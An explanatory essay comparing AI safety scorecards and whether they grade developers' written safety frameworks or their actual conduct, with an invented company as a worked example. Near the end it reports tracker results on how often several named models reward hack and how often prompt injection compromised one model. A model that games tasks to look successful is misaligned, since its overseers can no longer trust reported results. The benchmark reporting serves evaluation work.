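# Grading AI Developers on Written Safety Policies and on Conduct

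## What can a safety scorecard grade, and why do promises and behaviour come apart?

A safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades AI companies on how they handle the dangers of the models they build. Most of these companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train and release models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several non-profit groups publish scorecards, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best known.

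Graders see little of what happens inside AI companies, so they rely on policy documents, test reports, product launches, accounts from former employees and the occasional accident. Some of this evidence shows what a company has promised, and some shows what it has done. When the two conflict, the grade depends on which the grader gives more weight.

### Frameworks, system cards and if-then commitments

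A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete framework should contain: a method for finding risks, including ones not yet known; a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept; the safeguards that keep risk under that limit; and rules on who makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers. "Severe" has a fairly narrow meaning here. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns are help with biological weapons,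 cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a particular model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The framework, by contrast, covers models that do not exist yet. Outsiders checking whether a company ran the tests it promised usually start with the card, though the company writes both documents.

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on these. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if the company needs time to build the safeguards.

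In the primer's main example, a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That capability is the trigger for two safeguards. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A company that cannot manage both safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

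OpenAI's real threshold for biology is close to this. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, a model counts as "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place while the model is still under development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

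Until a model meets the condition that triggers a commitment, the company has little to keep or break beyond its duty to test. Testing is also less clear-cut than the wording of a threshold suggests. Nobody can run the direct experiment, which would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly set easier tasks instead, such as questions on biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that does badly on those could not replace an expert adviser. When a model does well, someone at the company, which also has a product to sell, has to judge how close the model is to the real threshold.

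### Three layers of promises

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet, which lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to test models before release, partly with independent experts; share information about risks; protect unreleased weights; make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities; help users recognise AI-generated content; report publicly on what their models can and cannot do; research harms to society; and build systems that help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

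Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024. They also note that the White House changed the scope of the commitments in September. The original text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The new text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so that the commitments would also apply to companies some way behind the leaders. The commitments had no enforcer. On the day of the original announcement, an Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

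The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to them at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to follow their own processes and report publicly on how they carry them out, except for sensitive information. They may change their approach later if they explain why in public.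 Companies have a mixed record of keeping the White House and Seoul promises.

The companies' own frameworks are the remaining layer and the most detailed. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a framework. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

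Safety frameworks also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework that August; Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. A grader therefore has to say which version of a framework was scored, and the company may have replaced it by the time the grade appears.

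For most of their short history, developers' safety frameworks were all voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still described its own that way in February. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the regulator a framework.

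### Four kinds of evidence

The material that a grader can draw on falls roughly into text, process, conduct and outcomes.

The text of a safety policy records what the company promises. Anyone can read it, and graders can check each other's readings and compare policies line by line. It is also the easiest evidence for a company to produce.

Process means the tests and reviews that the company carries out. The grader asks whether a red team, people who attack a model on purpose to find its failures, worked on this model before launch, for how long, and whether anyone from outside took part. The grader also asks whether a safety committee saw the results before the company decided to release the model. Answers come mostly from system cards, so the grader still relies on the company's word, but the claims are about past events, and a former employee or an outside tester could contradict them.

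Conduct covers the choices a company makes when safety conflicts with its other interests, such as whether to delay a launch, which documents to publish or withhold, and how to treat staff who object. Process also counts as conduct in the broad contrast with written policy, but it is worth treating separately because a company can run every test it promised and then release the model regardless of the results.

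Outcomes are how the models behave once people use them, and the harm they do. The public ultimately cares about outcomes, but they are a noisy basis for grading. A careless company may go years without an accident, and having hundreds of millions of users gives even a careful company more chances to have one. For the worst risks, evidence from outcomes also arrives too late to be useful. Stelling and colleagues note that the aviation and nuclear power industries could learn from their accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

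Corvane, an invented company, has a forty-page framework that sets thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities and lists the safeguards required at each. In it, the company also commits to a month of outside testing before every release, a system card on launch day, and protection for employees who raise concerns. In March a competitor announces a new model, and Corvane brings its own launch forward by three weeks. It gives the outside testers five days and publishes the system card seven weeks after launch. A safety engineer who had objected in writing leaves in April under a severance agreement that forbids her to criticise the company. By autumn nobody has reported any harm from the model.

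Corvane gets an A for the text of its framework, because nothing that happened in March changed it. It gets a D for conduct because of the rushed launch, the late document and the silenced engineer. Its grade for process falls in between, because the tests took place but were shortened. Outcomes look fine so far, but there is very little evidence.

On the American grade-point scale, an A is worth 4 and a D is worth 1. Corvane would score 3.25, slightly better than a B, on a scorecard that gives text three quarters of the weight and conduct one quarter. With the weights reversed, it would score 1.75, slightly worse than a C. A grader could also score adherence, meaning how closely a company's conduct matches its written policy. Corvane would score badly on adherence because it broke three specific promises in two months.

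### How the gap opens

Corvane may have been sincere when it wrote its framework. There is no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so, according to Wang and colleagues, a company may claim to take part and do nothing, do only part of what it agreed to, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify, while its public commitment gives the impression that something has changed. They add that even well-meaning companies can struggle when a measure works only if many firms adopt it together.

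Competition widens the gap between promises and behaviour. A company writes its promise when the conditions that would trigger it are distant and any sacrifice is hypothetical, but has to keep it when a model is ready to ship and a rival may be about to launch.

The wording of a promise matters as much as a company's will to keep it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Many also promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether such a promise has been kept or broken, so companies with vague policies show graders fewer breaches than companies with precise ones.

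A company can also close the gap between its promises and its behaviour by changing the promises. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A revision may be sensible, given how young the field is. But if a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is making an honest correction or backing away from a commitment.

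A company can also behave better than the public evidence suggests, and some presumably do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories never agreed to publish proof of what they did. A company may also have good security reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. A grader who finds no evidence that a company kept a promise therefore cannot conclude that the company broke it.

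### Who relies on the grades

In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety. Most of the public will see that judgement as a single letter grade in a news story. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an Agence France-Presse story from July 2026, led with the C+ that put Anthropic at the top of the Future of Life Institute's list. Mistral, the French company in last place, objected that the assessment did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify. A low grade could reflect a missing document or a reckless launch, and readers cannot tell which from the headline.

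More specialised users need different things from a grade. A regulator in California needs to know both what a company wrote and what it did, because the company's own text sets the standard it must meet. Investors want to gauge their exposure to AI-related risk, and businesses that build products on a frontier model want to know what liability or disruption they might inherit. A well-drafted framework does little to reassure either group if the developer skips its tests under pressure. Campaign groups use assessments to argue for binding rules, and a documented gap between what a developer promised and what it did is more useful to them than a low mark for drafting.

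Developers also read the grades, and Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. If a scorecard gives most of its credit for written policies, a developer can raise its grade fastest by improving the document, which a small policy team could probably do in a few weeks. Corvane would have to give up its March launch date to get the same improvement under a scorecard that weighs conduct more heavily.

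## How do existing scorecards divide credit between written policy and conduct?

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, researchers scored the safety policies of six AI companies against a list of best practices from the UK government. They gave credit only for the written text. They had little conduct to grade, because Anthropic had published the first version of its framework only a month earlier and hardly any company had had time to keep or break a detailed promise. Later graders have had more conduct to assess, and some include it in their scores.

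### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The institute groups the indicators into six domains and gives a letter grade for each.

Staff at the institute first collect evidence from system cards, research papers, policy documents, test results and press reports. They also send the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered for this edition. This edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The staff then arrange the evidence into grading sheets for a panel of seven outside experts.

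Each expert grades only the domains in their own field, using a written scale that describes what merits an A or an F. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains with equal weight.

The weights inside a domain are not fixed, so one expert may base a grade mostly on incidents and another mostly on benchmark results. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a company's score came from its documents.

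| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is probably right. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 points, OpenAI scored two hundredths of a point less, and every other company in the table received the highest grade whose value its score reached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives OpenAI a C. Because OpenAI missed a C+ by so little, its apparent fall since the winter may not mean much.

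The Future of Life Institute still lists the Summer 2026 edition as the current index on its home page, so that edition's grades and method are the latest.

### Sorting the 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute says its Risk Assessment domain covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", while its Safety Frameworks domain covers "published safety frameworks". The other four domains are more mixed. Sorting each indicator by what it mainly measures gives the following counts.

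| Domain | Text | Process | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The text indicators include the four on frameworks, two on the company's whistleblowing policy, and those on its strategy for existential risk and its legal structure. The remaining five cover its published specification of how its models should behave, its leaders' statements about extreme risks, and its support for three public documents: the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

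Process covers the six indicators on testing, plus the monitoring of models that the company uses internally. These indicators can reveal missing work that no document would replace. For example, the experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm.

Conduct is the most varied group. It includes military work, lobbying, safety research and support for outside researchers, the treatment of employees who raise concerns, and protective measures such as watermarks and privacy controls. It also includes disclosures, such as publishing the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot or answering the institute's survey. The outcome indicators are four sets of safety benchmarks and the record of major incidents.

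Some of these placements are debatable. The incident indicator covers both what went wrong and how the company responded, so it could count as conduct. The indicator on reporting incidents to governments mixes promises to report with actual reports. The Seoul indicator is the oddest case, because the institute describes it as a measure of adherence, but the grading sheet records who signed, whether a framework exists, and how far the company has implemented it. For Anthropic, the judgement about implementation comes from the company's own survey answer.

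The indicator counts understate the weight of text. If every expert weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, text would carry about 42% of the overall score, conduct 28%, process 21% and outcomes 9%. Text would exceed its 35% share of the indicators because the framework domain has only four, each worth one twenty-fourth of the total. The indicator for how a company's framework describes risk governance would therefore count for more than twice as much as the one for all serious accidents involving its products, which shares its domain with eight others and would be worth one fifty-fourth.

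The experts may weigh things unequally, and evidently did, since the institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with good benchmark results. The equal-weight figures are a baseline, and the true split could differ noticeably from them in either direction.

Two of the 37 indicators are new in this edition: major safety incidents and the company's response to them, and military use of AI. Both concern what companies and their products do rather than what companies write. But both are in the Current Harms domain, which counts for one sixth of the overall grade however many indicators it has. The new indicators therefore share that weight with benchmarks and privacy, and the weight of the framework domain is unchanged. To shift credit from text to conduct across the whole index, the institute would have to change the domain weights.

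The process indicators also depend largely on the companies' own system cards. The institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", and that its sources make it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. On the equal-weight baseline, then, more than 60% of the score depends largely on companies' own promises and test reports.

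### What the institute concludes about the gap

The Future of Life Institute knows that a company's conduct can differ from its written policies. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. According to the institute, the experts behind that edition saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices.

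The examples given for this gap are a lack of independent oversight, opaque threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm), thresholds that nobody can measure, and unclear triggers for safeguards. Most of these, though, are faults that a reader could find in the framework itself. A vague threshold is a weakness in what a company promised, and it doesn't show that the company fell short of that promise.

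The summer edition has better evidence. In it, the Future of Life Institute contrasts the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with those companies' commercial decisions and positions on legislation, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That conclusion is in tension with the index's own grading, which probably gives text more weight than any other component. One defence is that the experts can mark down a framework they do not trust, and several did criticise companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

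Experts also gave some credit for conduct in the framework domain, which is supposed to grade published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but each got a D-, one step below xAI, which has. The institute says the two companies got slightly higher grades because they have dedicated safety teams.

Grading written policies raises a further problem with Chinese companies. Voluntary commitments are common in the United States, whereas companies in China more often follow government standards and prepare for draft laws. The institute says it isn't obvious which kind of rule companies are more likely to obey, so it gives the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules and lets them decide. That seems fair, but some experts may give a company credit for a legal duty where others see only that it made no voluntary commitment.

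### One topic graded twice: whistleblowing

The split between policy and conduct is clearest in the index's treatment of whistleblowing (employees' reports of wrongdoing or danger). The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy and separately records what has happened to employees who spoke up.

The institute's staff grade policy quality by scoring 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards, from 0 to 10. The items cover how employees can report, how the company protects them and investigates their reports, how it maintains the reporting system, and whether the policy covers AI-specific concerns such as breaches of the safety framework. An item gets 0 if the institute has no information about it.

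On written policy, Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scores above 1.0. The top four companies are all weak on investigations or on checking that the system works.

Google's score shows how much credit a company can get for written policy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. Google's 5.6 is based on its answers to the institute's survey, so its policy, which the public cannot read, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published one.

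The track record covers known cases, the use of agreements that stop former employees from speaking, signals from leadership, leaks, and departures linked to safety. The institute suggests counting evidence from the past two years twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reform. This is one of the few explicit weights in the index.

Meta has the sharpest contrast. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. Meta brought an arbitration case under that agreement, and an emergency ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The experts said that enforcing the agreement, along with other cases of suppressing dissent, lowered Meta's grade.

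Meta's policy scored 10 for its ban on retaliation but 0 for making clear that agreements cannot stop safety-related whistleblowing. This gap was visible in the text, but it affected only one of 29 items, so the average hid it.

The experts pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. She had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, and OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason. The sheet also lists earlier resignations over safety and disputes over clauses that could strip departing employees of their equity.

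For Google DeepMind, the experts cited complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts. One of the company's AI engineers says Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes this. The same sheet lists a retaliation claim by a senior sales employee, though an employment judge later dismissed all three of her claims. An allegation can stay on a company's record after a judge has rejected it, although the institute did note the outcome in this case.

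The experts concluded that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were "not consistent with" their policies. Anthropic has had no publicly known retaliation case since the summer of 2025, and it renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. Anthropic received a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-, even though their policies scored almost the same. Their track records probably explain part of the difference, but the governance grade also covers legal structure, where Anthropic has unusual safeguards and Google DeepMind has none.

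Few of the known disputes concern catastrophic risks, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to an engineer who reported a breach of a safety framework. A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees are content or that nobody dares to speak. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about whether that deserved any credit.

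### SaferAI grades the document and nothing else

SaferAI, a French non-profit, takes a narrower approach than the index. In its assessment, introduced earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria follow the four parts of a complete framework, from finding risks to governance. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

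These scores look much harsher than the index's grades, partly because SaferAI takes its standards from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own framework domain, but its experts assign the grades. They gave a later version of Anthropic's framework a B-.

SaferAI's evidence comes from companies' written frameworks, though press coverage can make it sound as if SaferAI measures behaviour. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), for example, describes a scale on which 0% means that a framework does not mention a principle and 100% means that the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

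One of the 65 criteria is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scores 75% because its framework documents a similar role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each score 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score is 0%. The scores depend only on what the framework says, so a company would get no credit for an excellent risk officer its framework didn't mention, and would lose none for ignoring a risk officer whose role it described well.

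SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, acknowledged a similar effect in the group's 2025 ratings. He said Google scored fairly low, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling". If one company adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. They take this as evidence that better frameworks are feasible, and they are probably right. But it also means that a company with a median score could triple it by copying clauses from its competitors. The gain would be largest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. Large developers in California would at least be legally required to comply with any copied clauses they published.

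The main advantage of this method is that anyone can check its 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. Each score comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, so a company that thinks it deserved a higher score can point to the relevant passage. Nobody can do that with the confidential grades behind the Future of Life Institute's index. SaferAI has kept revising its ratings, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026.

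### Disclosure, research and the behaviour of models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University and first published in October 2023, grades developers on disclosure. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators on matters such as training data, computing power and rules for use. This goes a step beyond grading promises, because disclosure is an act. But developers get credit for publishing information regardless of what it shows, so a developer that discloses a poor practice can score higher than one that doesn't disclose a good one.

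Corvane, the invented company that published its system card seven weeks late, would lose no points on such an index if the graders looked in the autumn. They would find the full card, and the index would not record that customers had used the model for seven weeks without it.

The Future of Life Institute describes AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, as a detailed evaluation of how companies work to avert catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues group it with the institute's index as an assessment that goes well beyond frameworks. Stein-Perlman also tracked the safety research that companies published, and the institute still uses that record, adding newer work and companies he did not cover. He last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025. A score that includes conduct goes out of date with every launch, so keeping it current takes much more work than rereading a document when a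 new version comes out.

Customers can't learn from any of these scorecards how a particular model will behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point about the Future of Life Institute's grades, which it considers more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. The new Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, tests how models behave and ignores companies' documents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it runs models through 17 benchmarks as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

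One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another tests resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google had the best result on that benchmark, with attackers compromising its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

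These are different Google models, so the results do not contradict each other. But they show that a single grade for a company's outcomes would depend heavily on which of its models the grader tested and for what. The results also come from staged tests, which measure harm to real users only indirectly, and they reveal little about how a company makes decisions. If Corvane's model happened to behave well, Corvane would do well on the tracker even though it gave its outside testers only five days.

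## What are the arguments for grading the text and for grading the behaviour?

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. Its later assessment of twelve companies used only their frameworks. The reasons Stelling and colleagues give for the change are a good part of the case for grading text.

### The case for text

A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper or system card may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, or attacking a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If the company's current framework leaves the practice out, a grader can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Companies also publish very different amounts, so a grader who counts everything will tend to favour the largest companies. Grading twelve frameworks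 on the same questions is fairer.

But such scores can overrate careless companies and underrate careful ones. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but they built their criteria around practices they think companies ought to document publicly. That is a reasonable defence if the grade is meant to measure accountability, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how likely a company is to cause a disaster.

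Another argument for grading the text is that it can cover future models. Conduct only shows how a company handled the models it has already built, and the greatest worries are about more capable models that don't exist yet. A developer with a spotless record may never have faced a hard choice, but graders can at least read in its framework what it intends to do when it faces one.

An intention is worth little if the company drops it, and companies do rewrite their frameworks, as several did with their pledges to pause development. But anyone can compare the old and new versions and ask the company why it removed a detail. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that would oversee decisions, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the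 rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no figure.

Written promises also help people challenge a company. Corvane, the invented company, promised a month of outside testing and allowed five days. Because the promise was in the framework, the engineer who objected could point to a breach. Without it, she would have had only her opinion about how much testing is enough. A journalist could report the breach without understanding the tests, and in California it could lead to a fine.

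All this depends on precise wording. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to helping a company develop its own risk management than to letting outsiders hold it to account.

### What a clean record can show

The remaining argument for grading the text is that the worst outcomes have not happened yet, so graders cannot compare developers on how well they prevent them. For example, no one has started a pandemic with a frontier model's help. The absence of such disasters is very weak evidence that a developer's conduct is good.

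Take a developer that has made 20 major releases without a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that any one release leads to a catastrophe, and assume that *p* is the same for every release and that the releases are independent. The chance of 20 clean releases is then (1 − *p*)^20. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

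(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A developer that has made 20 releases without a catastrophe has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its catastrophe rate is below about 14% per release. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 15%. A developer that caused a catastrophe in one release out of ten, on average, would still have a 12% chance of getting through 20 releases without one. To show with the same confidence that its rate is below one in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

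The record also does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. For example, a careless developer with a 1% risk per release has an 82% chance of 20 clean releases, while a careful one with a 0.1% risk has a 98% chance. A grader who initially thought a company equally likely to be either kind should, after seeing 20 clean releases, raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 55%.

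Pooling the data doesn't help with this. If all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had 20 clean releases each, the upper limit for the group would fall to about 1.7%, but we couldn't use the pooled record to rank the companies. Assuming a constant risk is probably generous too, because later models are more capable than those in the record.

This is a strong argument against grading companies on catastrophes, but a much weaker one against grading conduct in general. Companies skip tests and publish documents late far more often than they cause disasters, so graders can count those lapses. If Corvane had cut its outside testing short in 5 of 20 launches, the 95% interval for its true rate of doing so would run from about 9% to 49%. That interval is wide, but it clearly separates Corvane from a company that almost never cuts testing short.

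Grading the text has the same problem. There are no catastrophes to count, so nobody can check whether companies with better frameworks cause fewer of them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make the industry substantially safer, but they acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk.

### The case for behaviour

Promises are easy to write, and this may have affected SaferAI's scores. On 16 of its 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the five could learn from the others, but also that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, with a framework that SaferAI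 discloses it helped to write. G42 may well keep every promise in the framework, but the score doesn't measure whether it will.

A company can also word a promise so loosely that the promise is hard to break. In SaferAI's assessment, all twelve companies scored below 25% on specifying how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. On a literal reading, Meta's model no longer meets that condition once a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

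Graders of text can partly address this problem by marking down vague wording. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". This is probably right, and it avoids a problem with grading conduct, which is that graders may find fewer breaches at a company that promised less. But graders who mark a policy down for vagueness still don't know what the company will do.

The Future of Life Institute's judgement that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy" gives some support to grading behaviour, but it is about leaders' public messages more than frameworks. Reviewers contrasted the public messaging of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with a company they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also criticised OpenAI for opposing California's Senate Bill 53 and for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month. These are good reasons to distrust executives'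 speeches as a guide to lobbying, but weaker reasons to distrust frameworks, since a company can oppose a bill and still run every test it promised.

Who does the grading also matters. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Those concerns may be justified, but a sceptical reader will find the panel's verdicts on conduct harder to check than SaferAI's scores.

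The more serious difficulty with grading behaviour is that outsiders see little of it. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Outsiders also see more of some companies' behaviour than others'. A company with many reporters watching it and many talkative former employees will look worse than an equally careless company that nobody writes about.

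It is also unclear whether small lapses predict large ones. Corvane published its system card seven weeks late, perhaps because the two people who write such documents were busy. If so, the delay is a poor guide to how the company would behave in a crisis. The shortened testing is better evidence, because the executives who put the launch date ahead of the tests would presumably also decide what to do about a dangerous model. Even so, executives who rush out a model they believe is harmless might stop one they thought could kill thousands of people, though nobody has the data to say how often they would.

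### Decoupling

Sociologists call gaps between policy and practice "decoupling" and have studied them for nearly fifty years. Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), where they argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because society expects them to, and that this brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves.

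Following all these formal rules closely would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the rules and the work separate. Managers leave daily decisions to professionals, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations in the same industry therefore tend to have similar formal rules but very different practices.

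Meyer and Rowan expected the gap to be widest where outsiders can't easily evaluate the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't as easily tell whether a school has taught its graduates well. The prevention of rare catastrophes is extremely hard to evaluate, as the 20 clean releases show. If the theory applies to AI companies, similar frameworks could hide large differences in how the companies behave.

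Decoupling needn't be dishonest. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were deliberate, while others emerged as local units reacted without coordination across the firm. A gap between a company's framework and its conduct therefore doesn't by itself show that the company meant to deceive anyone, though an unintended gap may leave the public no safer than a deliberate one.

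*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applied the same idea to technology companies, particularly to ethics staff who try to reconnect policy with practice instead of serving as "ceremonial props", a phrase the paper borrows from earlier work. Laws that require frameworks may not close the gap between policy and practice. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that regulatory pressure leads companies to add visible committees and reports without a matching increase in their control over what they deploy. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, but if it is right, a longer framework doesn't necessarily mean a safer company.

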